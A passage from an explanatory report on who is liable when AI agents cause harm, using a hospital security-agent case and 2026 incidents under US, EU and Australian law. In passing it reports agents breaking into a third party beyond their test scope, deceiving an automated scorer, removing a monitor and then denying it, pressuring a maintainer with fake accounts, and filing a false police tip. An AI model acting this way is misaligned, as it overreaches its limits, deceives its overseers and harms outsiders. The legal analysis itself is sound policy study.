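The analyst still watches the alerts, but the security lead is responsible for whether one person can handle them. The clinic's staff also need a direct phone number for the analyst, because they knew within a minute that something was wrong, long before anyone on the security team did.

Raftari's test of real oversight is whether a person has enough time, information and authority to change the outcome. In the clinic case, the analyst had authority but little time and poor information. The network manager had authority and could have taken longer than 20 seconds, but the request did not mention the clinic. The chief information officer had weeks to ask questions and could have refused to start, so she meets all three conditions. In general, the people who set up an open-ended objective have the most real control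 over it, and they are usually the furthest from the harm when it happens.

### The clinic, role by role

| Role | Part in causing the harm | Blame | Duty to prevent | Duty to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trained a model that took a clinic's traffic for an intrusion | None, unless it hid or carelessly missed this weakness | Test the agent and explain its limits | Help the investigation and correct the model |
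| Operator: the hospital, through its chief information officer | Gave the agent a broad aim and the power to isolate laptops | Substantial, for having no reliable way to update the list | Keep the aim, the list and the staffing adequate for all 90 days | Treat, inform and compensate the patient, and fix the process |
| Approver: the network manager | Extended the outage from 30 minutes to an hour | Some, for approving without asking what the laptop did | Check each request and act on reports of moved equipment | Explain the decision and correct the list |
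| Monitor: the night analyst | Did not end the isolation | Little or none, given her workload | Review alerts as well as time allows and report overload | Give an honest account |

The agent caused the outage more directly than any person did, but none of the other columns apply to it. The hospital can switch it off or replace it, which may prevent another outage but does not punish anyone.

The hospital carries most of the blame because it ran a three-month objective with a list that stayed correct only if somebody read an email. Clinics move often enough that this was bound to fail eventually. The chief information officer and the organisation share this blame, since nobody had given her a process for such changes and she had not asked for one. The network manager's share is harder to judge. His team had received the email, but he may not have seen it, and the agent's earlier requests had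 probably been right many times. How a court would divide the liability is a separate question.

These judgements depend on the details. If the alert had said that 12 clinic computers were offline and the analyst had closed it unread on a quiet night, she would deserve real blame. If other hospitals had reported the same mistake to the developer in week three and the developer had told nobody, much of the blame would move to the developer. The same would be true if the agent had bypassed a technical limit to isolate the laptop and the developer had known that its model tended to bypass such limits.

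Suppose instead that the hospital had done everything well. It had kept a live list of clinics, tested the agent on unusual laptops and staffed the night shift properly, but a storm had forced the clinic to move an hour earlier and nobody could have updated the list in time. Nobody would then be to blame, which is the kind of gap Matthias described. He points out that society often spreads the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance. The hospital would still owe the patient treatment, an explanation and compensation, because it had exposed her to the agent's mistakes for its own security without her agreement.

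## Whom does the law hold liable, and what must be reported?

The patient in the clinic case can sue the hospital, the developer or both, but not the agent, because it is not a legal person. It owns nothing, and no court can fine it or order it to pay. She has to bring her claim against a person or company involved with the agent, under rules that are mostly much older than AI.

### From the agent to a defendant

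Negligence is the most general route. The patient has to show that the hospital owed her a duty of care, fell short of it and injured her as a result. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, the American judge Learned Hand expressed carelessness as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. At one interruption to patient care per 200 isolations, the agent's 100 isolations would cause half an interruption on average. If an interruption does $400,000 of harm, the expected loss is $200,000. If a live list of clinics would have cost $30,000 and prevented most of that loss, the hospital was careless not to have one.

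The developer is harder to sue for negligence, because the patient has to show what a careful developer would have done differently, and most of the evidence is in the developer's training records and test results. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, still defends negligence as the main basis for suing AI developers, because it is flexible enough to cover models that do many kinds of work. The article proposes two changes. If a model did something closely analogous to a crime, the victim could go to a jury without further proof of carelessness. Developers would also owe compensation for some purely financial or emotional harm. The second change would matter to a company like Hugging Face, which had to investigate a break-in and rebuild its systems, because negligence law often excludes financial losses that don't come from an injury or physical damage.

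In a product liability claim, the person suing has to prove that the product was defective, but usually not that its maker was careless. American courts have not resolved whether software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida allowed product claims over a chatbot to go ahead in 2025, but the companies later agreed to settle, so no jury decided the claims.

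An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and trained them well. The hospital would therefore be liable for the mistake of the network manager who approved the second isolation in 20 seconds. The rule extends less easily to the AI agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of US law that judges often follow, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents in the legal sense. A court that wanted to treat the AI agent like an employee would also need a standard of care for it, and it isn't obvious whether that standard should be a careful analyst or other AI agents. Requiring human approval can therefore help the patient in court, because she can base her claim on the manager's hasty approval, which was an ordinary human mistake. Without that approval, she would have to base it on how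 the hospital set up the whole system.

Contracts mostly affect who pays in the end. The patient has no contract with the developer, but the hospital does, and commercial software contracts often cap the supplier's liability. If the hospital pays her $2 million and the cap is one year's fees of $100,000, the hospital recovers 5%. A post on the blog Hyperdimensional argues that contracts can deal with more harm to third parties than AI safety advocates admit, though not with catastrophes. That is partly right in the clinic case, since the contract could require the hospital to keep its list current and the developer to disclose known weaknesses. Contracts do much less for strangers, such as the software maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressured with fake accounts.

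### Can a defendant blame the AI?

After its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. The sum was small and the ruling does not bind other courts, but it is one of the few decisions on whether a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers.

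California has since ruled out the argument by statute. Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Such defendants cannot argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused harm to the plaintiff", according to *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025).

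The law creates no new claim, so the patient still has to prove negligence or a defect. The hospital could not defend itself by saying that the agent, rather than the hospital, had isolated the laptop. But a defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The hospital could therefore argue that nobody would have expected a whole clinic to depend on an office laptop, or that the developer should have caught the weakness.

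Foreseeability may still allow part of the forbidden argument, because the less predictable an agent is, the easier it is to claim that nobody could have foreseen what it did. A court could reply that the hospital knew it was deploying something unpredictable, and that some harmful isolation was foreseeable even if this one wasn't. That seems the better reading, since otherwise the law would favour whoever deployed the least predictable agent. No published decision appears to have settled the question.

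### The intent requirement in computer crime law

A person who had broken into Hugging Face the way OpenAI's agents did would have been easy to charge under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its main offence covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information. Other provisions cover reckless damage, or any damage that causes loss, but they also require intentional access.

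OpenAI intended its agents to attack an assigned test target, but nothing public suggests that anyone there intended them to enter Hugging Face's systems. A company's criminal intent normally comes from its employees, and an AI agent is not an employee. The agents' remarks that the attack was out of scope would be strong evidence of intent if a human hacker had written them, but here there is no person to whom that intent can be attributed.

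A prosecutor might turn to wilful blindness, the rule that someone who believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it is treated as knowing it. This also looks difficult, because the staff who let the run continue in June knew that agents were probing OpenAI's own research network, and that falls far short of believing the agents would break into another company. A developer that repeated the test today with the same open connection would have a much weaker excuse.

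The Act also lets victims sue, but it expressly bars suits for the negligent design of software. A claim that OpenAI built its agents carelessly would therefore have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

The Act also doesn't fit harm done without a break-in. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse parts that are open to them. Anyone could use the Philadelphia police form, so submitting the false tip probably wasn't unauthorised access.

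The Act fits better when a company deliberately sends an agent somewhere, because a court can then look for intent in the company's own decisions. Amazon used the Act to sue the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent kept entering Amazon's site after Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. No prosecutor is known to have brought charges over the 2026 breaches.

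### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under rules from 1985. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, so European claimants won't have to argue that it is one, a question American courts have left open.

The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court can take into account the product's ability to keep learning after release. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. It can presume a defect if the company refuses, or if a defect is likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If the hospital were in the EU, the patient could ask for the agent's logs and the developer's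 tests of how the agent distinguishes a clinic's computer from an office laptop.

Only natural persons can claim compensation, which covers death, injury, damaged property and the loss of data they don't use professionally. The patient qualifies, but a company such as Hugging Face doesn't. A manufacturer also isn't liable for a product it never put on the market, so it isn't liable for the internal research model behind most of the attack. Ramakrishnan also lists internal deployment among the limits of American product liability.

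The directive targets manufacturers and others in the supply chain, not users. The hospital would be liable under the directive only if it modified the agent so substantially that it became a manufacturer itself. Otherwise the patient's claim against the hospital is for ordinary negligence under national law. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove.

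### The EU AI Act's oversight duties

The EU AI Act tries to prevent harm, whereas liability rules apply after somebody has been hurt. For "high-risk" systems, the Act turns many of the practices in the hospital's authorisation record into legal duties. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A hospital that left one analyst with 40 alerts an hour would find it hard to show that she had enough support.

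These duties don't yet apply. This summer, EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some kinds of system and 2 August 2028 for others (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

Articles 14 and 26 may never apply to version B. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. That label depends mainly on intended use, such as deciding who gets into a school or acting as a safety component in critical infrastructure. The Act's preamble says that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. So the two articles probably would not cover the hospital's agent, even though it can cut off a clinic.

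Gardhouse and colleagues also think the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to agents. It assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment and that provider and user have clearly separate roles. But Version B's behavior changes from week to week, and the harm at the clinic came from the developer's model and the hospital's list combined.

Two exclusions in the Act matter for security work. The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. A European army's campaign-planning agent is therefore excluded, though the Act could cover the same product in a civilian logistics company. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. This second exclusion has become important because most of the 2026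 incidents happened during tests or internal work.

### Did OpenAI have to report the breach in Europe?

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Article 55 requires providers of the models with the greatest systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" and to secure the model and its infrastructure. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, which include death, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It is debatable whether the break-in at Hugging Face qualifies as serious harm to property.

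The larger obstacle is that these duties apply only to models on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the work, as The Next Web points out. The Commission has a better argument about the few agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, if that model was already on the EU market in July, though OpenAI could answer that it was still only testing.

The Commission was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said, without naming companies, that requests to leading providers covered security, external evaluation and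 how companies monitor the use of their models.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. A fine can reach 3% of a company's annual sales, but the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August, three weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face.

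Lawyers have questioned whether the Commission can overcome the research exemption. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument seems more promising than the reporting duty for models that a company also sells, because the provider has to assess their risks anyway. It is much harder to make for a model that never leaves the company. Nobody has tested either reading in court. If the companies are right, the Act's duties begin at release, and the agents in several of the year's worst incidents were running before release or outside any product.

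### What American states require

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that require incident reporting for the most advanced AI models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Its narrow definition covers certain thefts of a model and losses of control that cause death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

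The Hugging Face breach fits none of these categories well. It injured nobody and, as far as anyone knows, cost far less than a billion dollars. The agents also put more effort into deceiving an automated scorer than into deceiving people. OpenAI's agent that removed a monitor and then denied it comes closer to the last category, but OpenAI could argue that one engineering job did not raise the risk of catastrophe. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the California law, therefore recommends that the state ensure government receives enough information about serious incidents.

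The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that an earlier federal draft did not require actual harm for an incident to be reportable, but left out models that deceive their developers. A useful definition of a reportable incident would cover both break-ins that cause no harm and failed attempts to disable monitoring.

State prosecutors have meanwhile used general powers to gather evidence. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents about the breach, and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena, The Next Web reported. These steps don't establish that OpenAI broke any law.

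### The three federal bills

In early December, Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI before it, none of which had become law. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced the first version of one, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the breach. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

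Each of the three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would let states keep stronger laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
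| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule for release | No binding federal safety standards | Needs approval first | Must meet government safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on agents. It would require models to be tested before companies use them internally as well as before release, which would close a gap in the European rules. Its regulator could require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also includes incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers. But the Act is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law.

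It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This fits Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police well, since both were third parties that nobody had meant to involve in the test. The clinic is a harder case because the hospital intended its agent to isolate suspicious laptops, but not to cut off a clinic. If that counts as unintended, the developer could have to pay because the hospital's list was out of date. Open-ended objectives produce many such cases, so the final text would need to settle whose intention matters and how specific it has to be.

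### Australia after the Medicare breach

In addition to its taskforce and rapid review, Australia's government was planning a crackdown on AI by November, according to Information Age. The country had few laws written for such a case. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 had relied mostly on existing laws instead of new mandatory rules for risky AI.

Existing reporting duties fall mainly on the victim of an attack. Australia's data-breach scheme, for example, requires an organisation to act when someone gains access to personal information it holds. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached personal information, and the data was not OpenAI's. The scheme therefore gave OpenAI no clear duty to tell the agency about the breach, even though OpenAI knew about it and the agency did not.

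### Should the developer or the operator pay?

In most of the 2026 incidents the developer was also the operator, so the question of which one to hold liable doesn't arise. It does arise in the clinic case, where only the hospital could have known that the clinic had moved, but the developer was better placed to discover that its model tends to mistake busy machines for compromised ones.

If only the developer had to pay, the hospital would have less reason to keep its list up to date or staff the night shift properly. But a developer that never had to pay might leave a common flaw unfixed. Suppose the flaw costs each of 1,000 hospitals $20,000 a year and would take $2 million to fix. No single hospital would fund the repair, even though together they lose $20 million a year. Both parties should therefore bear some liability, and the operator's share should be larger if it chose a broader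 aim and broader permissions.

The patient also needs a defendant who can pay. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, has published a model product liability bill under which courts could hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, with shares based on what each contributed. If a court assigned 70% of a $2 million loss to the hospital and the hospital was bankrupt, the patient could still collect the full amount from the developer. This protects her well, but it lets careless operators with few assets leave the developer to pay their share.

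The Future of Life Institute (2026) has also drafted a stricter bill for catastrophic harm, which would give victims a remedy "without proving negligence, defect, or absence of human control". In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil defends strict liability by comparing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, where the person responsible pays for any harm even after taking every reasonable precaution.

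Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes more account of benefits to other people. A developer that pays for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit may withhold a useful product, and a good defensive agent would protect many patients who never pay for it. This is a fair objection to strict liability for ordinary use, but it is weaker for hacking tests with the safeguards off. Those tests are much closer to blasting, because outsiders bear the risk without knowing about it and the people running the test control nearly every precaution.

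Disclosure is the most difficult part. An article in Lawfare argues that the threat of expensive judgments can push developers towards safer practices. Ramakrishnan agrees that liability has a role but warns that it also discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. For example, when Anthropic searched its old transcripts for break-ins, the search could also identify people who could sue it, while a company that never searched would have had no findings to hand over.

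Lawmakers can reduce this problem without taking compensation away from victims. The strict liability bill would allow lawsuits for six years after the injury is discovered, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), so a company couldn't stay quiet until the deadline passed. Regulators could also lower fines for companies that report incidents promptly and raise them for those that conceal them. Similarly, pilots in the United States can often avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they promptly file a safety report.

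Hugging Face's chief executive wants the law to make companies publish their agents' traces after an incident. Regulators and victims should probably get the traces before the public does, because a trace can contain a working method of attack. Victims also need a legal deadline for the company whose agent broke in to notify them. If OpenAI had been required to notify Services Australia within 72 hours of documenting the Medicare breach, it would have done so 26 days sooner. That deadline would not have shortened the preceding weeks, when OpenAI had not yet found the breach in its own records.
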